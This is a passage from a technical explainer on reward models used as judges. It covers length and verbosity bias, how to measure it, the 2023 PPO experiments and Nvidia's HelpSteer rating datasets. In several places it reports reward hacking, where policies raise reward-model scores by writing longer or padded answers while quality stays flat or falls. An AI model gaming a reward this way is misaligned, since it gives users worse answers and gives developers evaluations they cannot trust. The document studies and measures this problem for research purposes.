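# Multi-attribute reward models as judges of response quality, and their length and verbosity biases

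## How reward models score answers, and what counts as a length bias

A reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and an answer and scores how good the answer is. Developers train it on judgments by people or by another AI system so that its score can stand in for a person's judgment. Most reward models return one overall score, but a multi-attribute reward model returns a separate score for each named quality, such as correctness or wordiness. Both kinds can serve as judges, which are automatic systems whose scores or choices replace human ratings, and both cost far less than paying people to rate every answer.

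Almost from the start, people have worried that reward models give long answers high scores partly for their length. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported this of a reward model trained to grade summaries. Testing for this bias takes care because better answers are often longer anyway.

### From language model to score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which depends on that token and everything before it. An output layer normally converts the latest hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To build a reward model, developers replace the output layer with a linear layer, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. *Training language models to follow instructions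 with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this design for the reward model behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents the same design as the default and applies the linear layer to the last token's hidden state, because only that state depends on the whole answer.

For example, if the last token's hidden state is (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) and the weights are (1.2, 0.4, 0.9), the score is 0.6 − 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.0. Real hidden states hold thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

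To score several attributes instead of one, a reward model needs only more weights in its final layer. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Nvidia, used a linear layer with five outputs, one per attribute. The five scores therefore differ only in how that layer weights the same hidden state.

### Two ways to train it

Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the scores fit the human judgments badly. The two most common losses need different kinds of data.

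The more common one uses preference pairs: two answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one the annotator chose. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the first answer wins:

P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of chosen − score of rejected))

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the difference is 1.0, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, so training would push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected one's down. Annotators can also rank several answers at once. Those who labelled data for Ouyang and colleagues ranked four to nine at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

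Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 1.0, because only the gap enters the formula. Wang and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every score for one prompt does not change the loss, and that this amount can differ between prompts. So an answer that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another.

A regression reward model avoids this by predicting the rating itself. Annotators rate each answer, usually from 0 to 4, and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and rating. Suppose annotators gave an answer 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity, and the model predicts 2.5, 3.0, 4.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The squared errors are 0.25, 1.0, 0, 0.25 and 0, with a mean of 0.30. An error of one point adds four times as much to the loss as an error of half a point.

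Ratings and pairwise preferences each lose some information. Ratings are coarse, and preferences don't place answers on a common scale. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of label for the same answers. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness ratings were equal. The team also trained reward models of both types from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, and their accuracy was similar on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which the judge has to score the better of two answers higher. Plain Bradley–Terry training on preferences reached 91.5%, regression on all five rated attributes 92.4%, and regression on helpfulness alone 93.0%. The four extra scores did not improve accuracy on that test, but they break the judgment down by attribute.

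### The five attributes, and why verbosity is not length

The usual five attributes come from Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, the first of Nvidia's datasets of human ratings:

- helpfulness: how useful the answer is overall, given what the user wanted;
- correctness: whether the answer is free of errors and covers everything the prompt asked for;
- coherence: whether the answer is clear, consistent and free of repetition;
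- complexity: how advanced the language is, from a child's vocabulary to an expert's;
- verbosity: how wordy or detailed the answer is for what the prompt asked.

A 4 for correctness is good. A 4 for verbosity is only a description, and for a yes-or-no question it describes a fault.

Verbosity also differs from length, which is a count of tokens, words or characters that a program can compute without the prompt. Annotators rate verbosity relative to the prompt, and their guidelines state that two answers of the same length can get different verbosity ratings. Sixty words are a lot in reply to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" but very few for an explanation of how vaccines work.

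Wang and colleagues argue in the HelpSteer2 paper that predicting verbosity separately helps a model distinguish wordiness from quality. That is plausible, but the loss does not guarantee it. If annotators rate longer answers as more helpful, the model lowers its squared error on helpfulness by reproducing that link, whatever it predicts for verbosity. Correctness is also tied to length, because its definition requires an answer to cover everything the prompt asked for, and covering more usually takes more words.

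### What people use the scores for

The simplest use of a reward model is to compare two systems by running both on the same prompts and averaging each system's scores. Developers also filter training data by discarding answers that score low. A fixed cut-off across prompts makes more sense with a regression model, because its scores share a scale. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The scores can also label preference pairs for training another model. The HelpSteer2 team generated ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts, then used the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. The score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

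This last use is the one that gave reward models their name. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect human comparisons, train a reward model on them, and then train a policy, the language model that writes the answers, to raise the reward model's score. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

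reward = score − β × log(probability of the answer under the policy / its probability under the original model)

The penalty grows as the policy drifts towards answers that the original model would hardly ever have written, and β sets its strength. If the penalty is too weak, training raises the score at the expense of quality. In summarisation experiments, people liked the summaries better after light optimisation but less after more of it, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning both favour whatever raises the score, so faults in the reward model carry over to the answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts verbosity among the surface features that policies exploit in this way.

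### Length bias and three ways to measure it

Papers often define length bias in only one direction. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, defines it as reward models often giving long answers high scores regardless of how helpful they are. A broader definition is any change in score, up or down, that length causes when the quality of the answer is held fixed. Holding quality fixed is hard, and the common measures differ mainly in how strictly they control for it.

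The easiest measure of length bias is the pooled correlation between score and length, computed over a large set of answers to many prompts. It ranges from −1 (longer answers always score lower) to 1 (longer answers always score higher). A plot of 4,000 answers in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) shows scores rising strongly with length. But pooling mixes prompts that call for long answers with prompts that call for a word or two, and a Bradley–Terry model can score every answer to one prompt higher than every answer to another. The training loss doesn't constrain these offsets between prompts, yet they can affect the pooled correlation.

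Computing the correlation within each prompt and then averaging across prompts removes the differences between prompts. It also matches best-of-n selection, where every candidate answers the same prompt. The result can differ greatly from the correlation over pooled answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) scored 64 answers to each of 512 prompts with five reward models. The average absolute correlation was 0.316 over the pooled answers and 0.10 within prompts.

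Even within one prompt, a positive correlation between length and score does not prove a length bias. The scores below are invented and come from three judges. One scores quality alone, one scores length alone (a point for every 50 words), and one doubles the quality but deducts a point for every 100 words. Answers A to D are ordinary answers to one prompt, and the longer ones are better because they cover more of what the prompt asked. The last row is answer A padded to 200 words with no change in quality.

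| Answer | Words | True quality | Quality alone | Length alone | Quality minus length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 100 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 150 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| D | 200 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| A, padded | 200 | 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

On answers A to D, score and length have a correlation of 1 for all three judges, including the one that penalizes length. Only the padded answer distinguishes the judges. One leaves its score unchanged, another raises it by three points, and the third lowers it by one and a half.

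Forcing the correlation between score and length to zero therefore may not improve a judge. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two methods of weakening this correlation lowered the judges' overall accuracy. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

### Matched pairs

The padded row is an example of the remaining measure, matched pairs, which compares two versions of an answer that differ only in length. In an early, related test, Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits to improve summaries, then checked how often the larger of their reward models scored the improved version higher. It did so for 82.8% of all edits, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. For edits that also shortened the summary, the figures were 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people. These pairs differ in quality as well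 as length, but the human figures provide a baseline, and the model falls further below it when the better summary is shorter.

Fein and colleagues paired correct and wrong answers to grade-school maths questions, where correctness can be checked. For each question they took a wrong answer (184 words on average) and a correct one (171 words), and had a language model write a longer version of the correct one (477 words). They then counted how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. A reward model without a length bias should do equally well with the short and long versions. The table shows these results along with two correlations for the same models. Both correlations use RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench. One is pooled over all its answers, and the other is calculated within prompts on its maths questions.

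| Reward model | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation, maths | Short correct answer beats wrong one | Long correct answer beats wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.297 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | 0.030 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.022 | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | −0.005 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | −0.024 | 79.3% | 67.5% |

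DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, favours longer answers on every measure. It does no better than chance when the two answers are of similar length, but appears competent when the correct one is long. The other four are recent models whose developers curated the training data to remove a preference for wordy answers. For these models, the correlation between length and score nearly disappears within prompts. It is positive for all four when prompts are pooled, so the pooled figures alone would wrongly suggest that they favour length. In the matched pairs, the long version does worse by 7.5 to 25 percentage points.

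The judge here compares a wrong answer with a correct school maths solution padded to nearly three times its length. The padding may justify scoring the solution below its short version, but it is hard to defend scoring it below a wrong answer because of its length.

A rewrite meant to change one feature of an answer usually changes others too. For example, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, tested whether a reward model responds to an answer starting with a vowel, which it should not. A film review full of typos that began with "It" scored −7.6. A language model rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. *RATE* instead has the model rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again, and compares the two rewrites. The second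 rewrite, which began with "It" and had no typos, also scored −5.6, so the vowel had no effect.

Reber and colleagues applied this double rewrite to several leading reward models and estimated a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers had suggested. They concluded that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. To prove that the method works, they assume that the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. This assumption is easy to accept for typos but less so for length, because lengthening an answer can introduce mistakes and shortening one can remove facts.

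## The 2023 experiments that traced longer answers to the reward model

In October 2023 two research groups investigated why language models write longer answers after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a pattern developers had noticed for years. The longer answers might be better, or the reward model might be scoring length itself. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these explanations by measuring how much of the gain in score remained when they compared answers of similar length. Their models were small, and the problem has since changed. Several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalise long correct answers. But much of the later work on length bias responds to the 2023 experiments.

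### Three datasets and longer answers

The team used three public sets of preference pairs. WebGPT holds about 19,600 comparisons in which people chose between two long answers to a general question. Stack takes technical questions from the StackExchange forums and treats the answer with more upvotes as the preferred one; the team used 100,000 of its pairs. RLCD consists of conversations with synthetic labels, and the team used 40,000 of them. A language model wrote both answers, and the rejected answer is the one whose prompt included an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

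For each dataset, the researchers trained a Bradley–Terry reward model, then trained a policy to raise the reward model's score using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The models were versions of LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

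Some of the added text was padding. Before training, the WebGPT policy used one sentence about muscle memory to explain why adults don't roll out of bed. After training, it wrote seven sentences and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. Other answers improved. On a multiple-choice question about which mixture a strong magnet can separate, the policy picked paper cups and plastic cups before training. After training, it correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails and discussed all the other options.

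Answers also grew longer without PPO. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for experiments with human and simulated feedback, answers averaged 278 characters before any optimisation. Best-of-n selection with a reward model trained on human preferences raised the average to 479 characters with n = 4 and to 680 with n = 128. Selection does not change the policy, so the extra length came from the reward model's scores.

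### How much of the gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues split the rise in score into a part that came from longer answers and a part that did not. The method has four steps:

1. Take answers from the policy before and after training, and score them all with the reward model.
2. Sort the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide.
3. In each bucket, subtract the average score before training from the average score after it.
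4. Average these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers, and divide the result by the total rise in score.

For example, suppose that before training, 80 of 100 answers are in a short bucket and score 0 on average, while 20 are in a long bucket and score 1. After training, 20 are short and score 0.1, and 80 are long and score 1.1. The overall average rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. Within each bucket the gain is only 0.1, which is 14% of the total. The other 0.6 comes from answers moving from the short bucket to the long one.

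The real results were these (the shares differ slightly from what the rounded gains would give):

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in score | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length buckets | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain within buckets | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, answers of a given length scored almost the same after training as before, and about 98% of the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. Length accounted for about 73% of the gain on RLCD and 47% on Stack. Tripling the penalty for drifting from the original model changed length's share to 84.9% on WebGPT, 80.9% on RLCD and 43.5% on Stack.

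The team gave two reasons for the difference on Stack. Answers there were already close to the maximum length, so the policy could not gain much by extending them. Features other than length may also affect the reward on technical questions. The length limit makes the 53.4% hard to interpret, since a policy that can't write longer answers has to increase its reward in other ways, however much the reward model favours length.

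The split also can't show whether the longer answers deserved their higher scores. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that people may have good reason to prefer longer and more informative answers.

### A reward that counts only length

To compare policies without relying on the reward model, the team used a panel of 12 simulated raters from *AlpacaFarm*. Each rater is an OpenAI model prompted to choose the better of two answers. On 500 held-out prompts, the panel preferred the trained policy to the original model 58% of the time on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 63% on RLCD.

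The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that takes nothing but length into account:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

On WebGPT, the target length was 156 tokens. An answer of exactly that length earned a reward of 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens earned 0.5. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model still applied.

The policy trained on this formula beat the original model 56% of the time on WebGPT, against 58% for the policy trained with the reward model. On RLCD it won 64% of the time, against 63%. In direct comparisons between the two trained policies, the one trained on length won 48% of the time on both datasets. For these raters, using a reward model trained on thousands of preference pairs therefore produced little improvement over rewarding token count alone.

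The results differed again on Stack. The policy trained on length did about as well against the original model as the standard policy did (win rates of 59% and 58%), but it won only 43% of direct comparisons with the standard policy, so the reward model had contributed something more than length. Oddly, the policy trained on length ended up averaging 252 tokens, even though the target was 200 and the original model already averaged 203.

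All these win rates come from language models that may themselves favour long answers. In *AlpacaFarm*, the simulated raters picked the longer answer 64% of the time, and people 62%. These figures don't establish a bias, because the longer answers may have been better. But if the raters do reward length, a win for a policy trained to write longer answers is weak evidence of quality.

Rater bias can't be the whole explanation, though. Singhal and colleagues also sampled eight answers from the original model and kept the longest. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons with ordinary answers from the same model, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD the longest of eight averaged 117 tokens and won 52%, while the trained policy averaged 98 tokens and won 64%. Training on length must have also changed the answers in some other way that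 the raters liked, but the team did not identify the change.

Attempts to limit answer length during PPO also suggest that the reward model drives the growth. The team tried a stronger drift penalty, a direct penalty on length, leaving out answers above a length limit, and rescaling the reward scores. Some of these runs failed to train properly. In the rest, answers still became longer than the original model's, and they received lower reward scores than the standard policy's. In some cases, raters liked them about as much as the standard policy's answers. On WebGPT, for example, rescaling held answers to 128 tokens instead of 230, and they won 49% of comparisons with the standard policy's.

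### Balancing the preference data

The reward models' scores correlated strongly with answer length. Singhal and colleagues computed the correlation within sets of eight answers, apparently all to the same prompt, and averaged it across sets. The average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

The preference data were an obvious possible source of the bias toward longer answers. The longer answer is labeled as preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. The team therefore balanced each dataset so that length no longer predicted the label. For example, if the preferred answer was about 20 tokens longer than the rejected one in 300 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in only 200, they dropped 100 of the 300. They did the same for every size of gap.

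The researchers also tried to train the reward model to favor relevant answers by adding mismatched pairs, in which a rejected answer to the right question counts as better than a good answer to a different question. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs and the correlation between its scores and answer length.

| Training data | WebGPT accuracy | WebGPT correlation | Stack accuracy | Stack correlation | RLCD accuracy | RLCD correlation |
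|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70% | 0.55 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80% | 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation with length on WebGPT, but accuracy fell almost to 50%, the level of random guessing. The original model had been only slightly more accurate than the length rule (61.5% against 55.7%). On Stack, balancing also removed the correlation, but the model was still clearly better than chance. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation. The reward model there must have learned some feature that correlates with length, even from pairs in which length didn't predict the preferred answer.

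The balanced Stack reward model gave the best result of these experiments. A policy trained with it wrote shorter answers than the original model and beat the standard policy in 57% of comparisons. The corresponding policy on RLCD won only 44%. On RLCD, the mismatched pairs lowered the reward model's correlation with length from 0.67 to 0.43, but the policy's answers grew to 112 tokens, compared with 94 under standard training. Lowering the correlation on sampled answers evidently doesn't guarantee that a policy trained with the reward model will write shorter answers.

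Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, repeated the balancing on WebGPT with another 7-billion-parameter model, Vicuna. The correlation fell from 0.51 to −0.11, and accuracy fell less than before, from 62.2% to 59.1%. The drop in accuracy was small because two large changes partly offset each other. The reward model's error rate rose from 19% to 44% on pairs where annotators had favoured the longer answer. On the remaining pairs it fell from 64%, which is worse than chance, to 37%.

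Training with the balanced reward model shortened answers to 125 tokens, from the starting model's 198. Judged by GPT-4o, the resulting policy won 25% of comparisons with the standard policy, lost 45% and tied the rest. Bu and colleagues add that in their preliminary experiments, the trend towards longer answers did not appear with every model and dataset.

### How the preference arises during training

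An imbalance of 55.7% to 44.3% seems too slight to produce a correlation of 0.72. To find out what happened during training, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five epochs, or passes through the data. From the second epoch on, they recorded the margin (the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's) for every training pair.

For most pairs the margin stayed close to zero throughout training, which means the reward models were learning very little from most of the data. Only a minority of pairs had clear margins. The team then grouped the pairs by average margin and checked how often the preferred answer in each group was the longer one. This happened more often in groups with larger margins. For some pairs the margin was large and negative, meaning the model scored the rejected answer much higher than the preferred one. In nearly all of these pairs, the rejected answer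 was the longer one.

The team attributes strong length bias to reward models' failure to find clear features in the data. A small model has trouble judging whether an answer about binocular vision is accurate, but it can easily detect length. Because the longer answer is labeled better slightly more than half the time, relying on length lowers the loss. WebGPT fits this account well. It was the smallest dataset, its margins clustered most tightly around zero, and it had the highest correlation with length and the lowest share of gain within buckets.

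Removing the pairs with the most extreme margins did not eliminate the correlation between reward and length. A reward model trained on only the middle half of the WebGPT pairs still had a correlation of 0.67, so a few unusually easy examples can't be the only cause. Using a somewhat larger base model, LLaMA-2 13B, made the reward models only marginally more accurate.

The same training method can also produce a preference for shorter answers, depending on what the annotators judge. When the team trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO with that model did not lengthen the answers. Refusals are often both short and harmless.

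Answers also grew longer when the team used direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. Average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. In ordinary training the policy learns the preference for length through the reward model, but the preference originates in the pairs and in what a model can easily learn from them.

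### A second set of reward models

The other study from October 2023, *Loose lips sink ships*, came from a team at Fudan University in Shanghai. It plotted 4,000 answers scored by a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, which mixes preferences about both qualities. The team described the correlation between score and length as strong, but the coefficients in the appendix are a modest 0.39, 0.28 and 0.18 for reward models built on three different language models. The mix of preferences may partly explain why these are lower than the figures of 0.55 to 0.72, if harmlessness labels favour short answers and helpfulness labels favour long ones.

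PPO lengthened the answers by about 2%, 7% and 34% respectively, with the largest increase where the correlation was weakest. As with the mismatched pairs on RLCD, the correlation was a poor predictor of the policy's behavior.

The Fudan team treats length as a confounder, a feature that affects the score and is correlated with the features that matter. Annotators may prefer longer answers, and a reward model that learns this shortcut can still do well on held-out pairs from the same source, because the shortcut works there too. The shortcut fails when the policy starts writing answers unlike those in the data. In a summarisation experiment, the team removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, and the average summary length rose from 51 to 220. GPT-4 preferred the policy with the penalty in 58% of comparisons.

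Their fix trains two models together on the same pairs. A small model receives inputs with random noise added, which obscures the meaning but preserves the length, so it learns to rely on length. This reduces how much the main model learns to do the same. Only the main model supplies the reward. The method lowered the three correlations to 0.30, 0.22 and 0.15, and human judges gave the resulting policy a win rate of 57% against standard PPO. Later methods such as ODIN separate length from quality inside a single reward model.

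### From one score to several

Every reward model in these two studies returns a single score, so the correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 do not estimate the length bias of a multi-attribute model. Neither team tested whether scoring attributes separately reduces that bias. In the HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues cite *A Long Way to Go* among their reasons for proposing attribute ratings as a remedy.

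Different attributes may relate to length in different ways, as helpfulness and harmlessness did in separate reward models. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) describes a policy trained with three reward models at once, for relevance, factuality and completeness. The relevance and completeness scores conflicted during training, since extra information can make an answer more complete but less relevant. Adding such scores together may reduce or strengthen the length bias, depending on the weights.

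The mechanism that Singhal and colleagues describe could still operate within each attribute. A model that can't tell whether an answer is correct may use length to predict correctness, just as their models used it to predict preference. This could happen even when human ratings are only weakly correlated with length. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between an answer's length and its helpfulness rating. But longer answers were also preferred only slightly more often in the WebGPT labels, and the reward model trained on those labels followed length far more closely than the labels did.

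## HelpSteer and HelpSteer2: human ratings on five attributes

A preference pair records which answer was preferred but not why, so a reward model can fit the labels by favoring longer answers, as in the 2023 experiments. In the HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues call such preferences a black box. They instead asked people to rate each answer on the five attributes, partly to make models less likely to mistake length for quality.

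Length was only one reason for HelpSteer, which began in June 2023, four months before the experiments of Singhal and colleagues appeared. The project grew out of SteerLM, an Nvidia training method in which one model predicts attribute scores for existing answers and a policy then learns to write answers that match the scores a user requests. The team had been using SteerLM with Open Assistant, a dataset in which volunteers rated answers for quality, creativity and humour. The resulting policy sometimes wrote answers that were wrong, incoherent, oversimplified or too wordy, and creativity and humour have little to do with those faults.

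SteerLM also uses verbosity and complexity as settings to control a model's answers. Raising the requested verbosity increased the average answer length from 422 to 1,125 characters. The HelpSteer paper lists verbosity among the things that may make an answer helpful, because longer answers may contain more relevant information, so the verbosity rating does not simply measure a fault.

### The rating scales

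These are the guidelines' definitions of the lowest, middle and highest ratings on the two descriptive scales:

| Rating | Verbosity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | As concise as possible, with nothing beyond what the prompt asked for | Very easy language that children can understand |
| 2 | Average length for the prompt | Language for someone with a high-school education |
| 4 | Particularly long, wordy or detailed for what the prompt asked | The technical language of an expert, such as a lawyer or doctor |

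The guidelines for both datasets include rated examples. The first two and the last rows below come from HelpSteer2, and the rows about blue light come from HelpSteer.

| Prompt | Answer | Words | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this paragraph contain religious comments, yes or no? | "No" | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same | A full sentence saying that there are none | 8 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
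| Summarise a passage on blue light in two sentences | The passage's opening sentence, copied | 15 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| The same | An accurate two-sentence summary | 39 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| List ways to prevent and treat eczema | Twenty items, the last cut off mid-word | about 120 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The 8-word sentence and the 39-word summary have the same verbosity rating, and the 15-word copied sentence has a lower rating than both. A model that only counted words could not reproduce these ratings.

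A high verbosity rating does not distinguish padding from useful detail. The guidelines tell annotators to give a 4 whether the length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". The other ratings are supposed to capture padding. The definition of coherence rules out repeated information, and in HelpSteer2 the correctness form has a checkbox for irrelevant information. Marking answers down for high verbosity alone would penalise useful detail as well as padding.

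### From one rater per answer to at least three

HelpSteer2 has fewer answers than HelpSteer, but the team spent much more effort on each one.

| | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated answers in the final dataset | 37,120 | 21,362 |
| Prompts | 10,459 collected | 10,681 in the final dataset |
| Answers per prompt | 4 | 2 |
| Who wrote the answers | One Nvidia model with 43 billion parameters | Several Nvidia models (86%), Mixtral (8%) and people (6%) |
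| Where the prompts came from | About half from contractors, half from templates | Over 95% from ChatGPT users |
| Raters | About 200 | About 1,000 |
| Raters per answer | 1 | At least 3 |
| Average answer length | 497 characters | 1,493 characters |

The data-labelling company Scale AI supplied the raters for both projects. HelpSteer's raters had to pass an English assessment and a test on 35 sample answers. They scored each answer without comparing it to the others, a method Wang and colleagues chose because it scales well. Going from four answers per prompt to eight doubles the work of rating them, but comparing every pair would take 28 comparisons instead of 6.

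For HelpSteer2, each rater scored both answers to a prompt one after the other. An early analysis suggested this would make the scores better calibrated, since a rater who finds one answer much better should score it clearly higher. Three people initially rated each answer. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated it, which brought the average to 3.41 raters per answer.

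The team then discarded about half of the ratings. It kept only the three ratings that agreed best, removed raters who were unreliable or often disagreed with others, and dropped both answers to a prompt if the remaining helpfulness ratings for either answer differed by more than two points. This last step removed about 10% of the samples.

HelpSteer2, the smaller dataset, produced a much better judge. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter language model on each dataset, and its accuracy on RewardBench was 66.1% with HelpSteer and 88.8% with HelpSteer2. The prompts and answers had also changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra raters alone.

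### How far the raters agree

To measure agreement, the team used quadratic weighted kappa, a version of a statistic called Cohen's kappa. It compares how far apart two people's ratings of the same answer are with how far apart they would be by chance:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference on the same answer / average squared difference after pairing the ratings at random)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Squaring the gap between ratings makes a gap of four points count sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

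For example, suppose one person rates five answers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another rates them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3. They differ by one point on one answer, so the average squared difference is 0.2. Pairing every rating from the first person with every rating from the second gives an average squared difference of 3.4. Kappa is 1 − 0.2/3.4, or 0.94.

Now suppose the answers are all good, and the two people rate them 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4, 4, 4, 3, 3. They again differ by one point on one answer. But random pairing now gives an average of only 0.44, because the ratings hardly vary, and kappa falls to 0.55.

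These are the values for HelpSteer2 at three stages:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| Final dataset | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Much of the difference in kappa between helpfulness and the lower-scoring attributes of coherence, complexity and verbosity probably comes from how little the ratings for those three vary, rather than from people finding them much harder to rate. Their standard deviations are between 0.65 and 0.76, compared with 1.27 for helpfulness. If each published rating is the average of three people's, a rough calculation from the standard deviations and kappas puts the typical gap between two raters at a little under one point for all five attributes. A gap of that size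 lowers kappa much more when most answers are within a point of each other than when they range from useless to excellent.

### What removing disagreement does to the figures

Some of the rise in kappa comes from better rating. The team clarified the guidelines on unclear cases, such as whether raters should consider earlier turns of a conversation when judging coherence. But discarding ratings that disagree raises kappa even if nobody rates more carefully. If five people rate an answer 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4, and only the three closest ratings (3, 3 and 4) are kept, the spread shrinks from four points to one and the average rises from 2.2 to 3.3. The published figures don't separate this effect from that of better rating.

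The effect of selection is clearer in the last step, which removed samples based only on disagreement about helpfulness. Kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and 0.078 for correctness, but by only 0.012 for verbosity and 0.011 for complexity. Later datasets in the series also filter by agreement. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues again kept the three most similar annotations per task before reporting agreement above 0.791. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) excludes samples with large disagreements from reward model training but releases them publicly so that others can study them.

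*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzes HelpSteer2 with all the individual ratings restored, including those for samples the HelpSteer2 team had dropped. It reports a weighted kappa of 0.389, but this may measure agreement on which of two answers people preferred rather than on the ratings themselves, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.791. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 24% of pairs, even after the researchers set aside cases with only ties or slight preferences.

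The researchers then examined a sample of these disagreements by hand and labelled the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Verbosity was the most common, playing a part in 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, compared with 32% for formatting, 24% for errors in the answers and 10% for complexity. These labels are judgments, and agreement between the researchers was only moderate (a kappa of 0.58). Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects differences in taste rather than careless rating.

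If so, filtering by agreement removes many cases in which some people want a long answer and others want a short one, so the final dataset makes people look more united about length than they are. Averaging has a similar effect on the remaining cases. Zhang and colleagues trained a regression reward model on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings. It scored the better answer 1.57 points higher on average when raters agreed. The gap was still 1.34 points when raters strongly favoured opposite answers, so a user could not tell from the scores that people were split.

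### Which ratings go with helpfulness

Wang and colleagues computed the correlation between each attribute and helpfulness over all the answers in each dataset:

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
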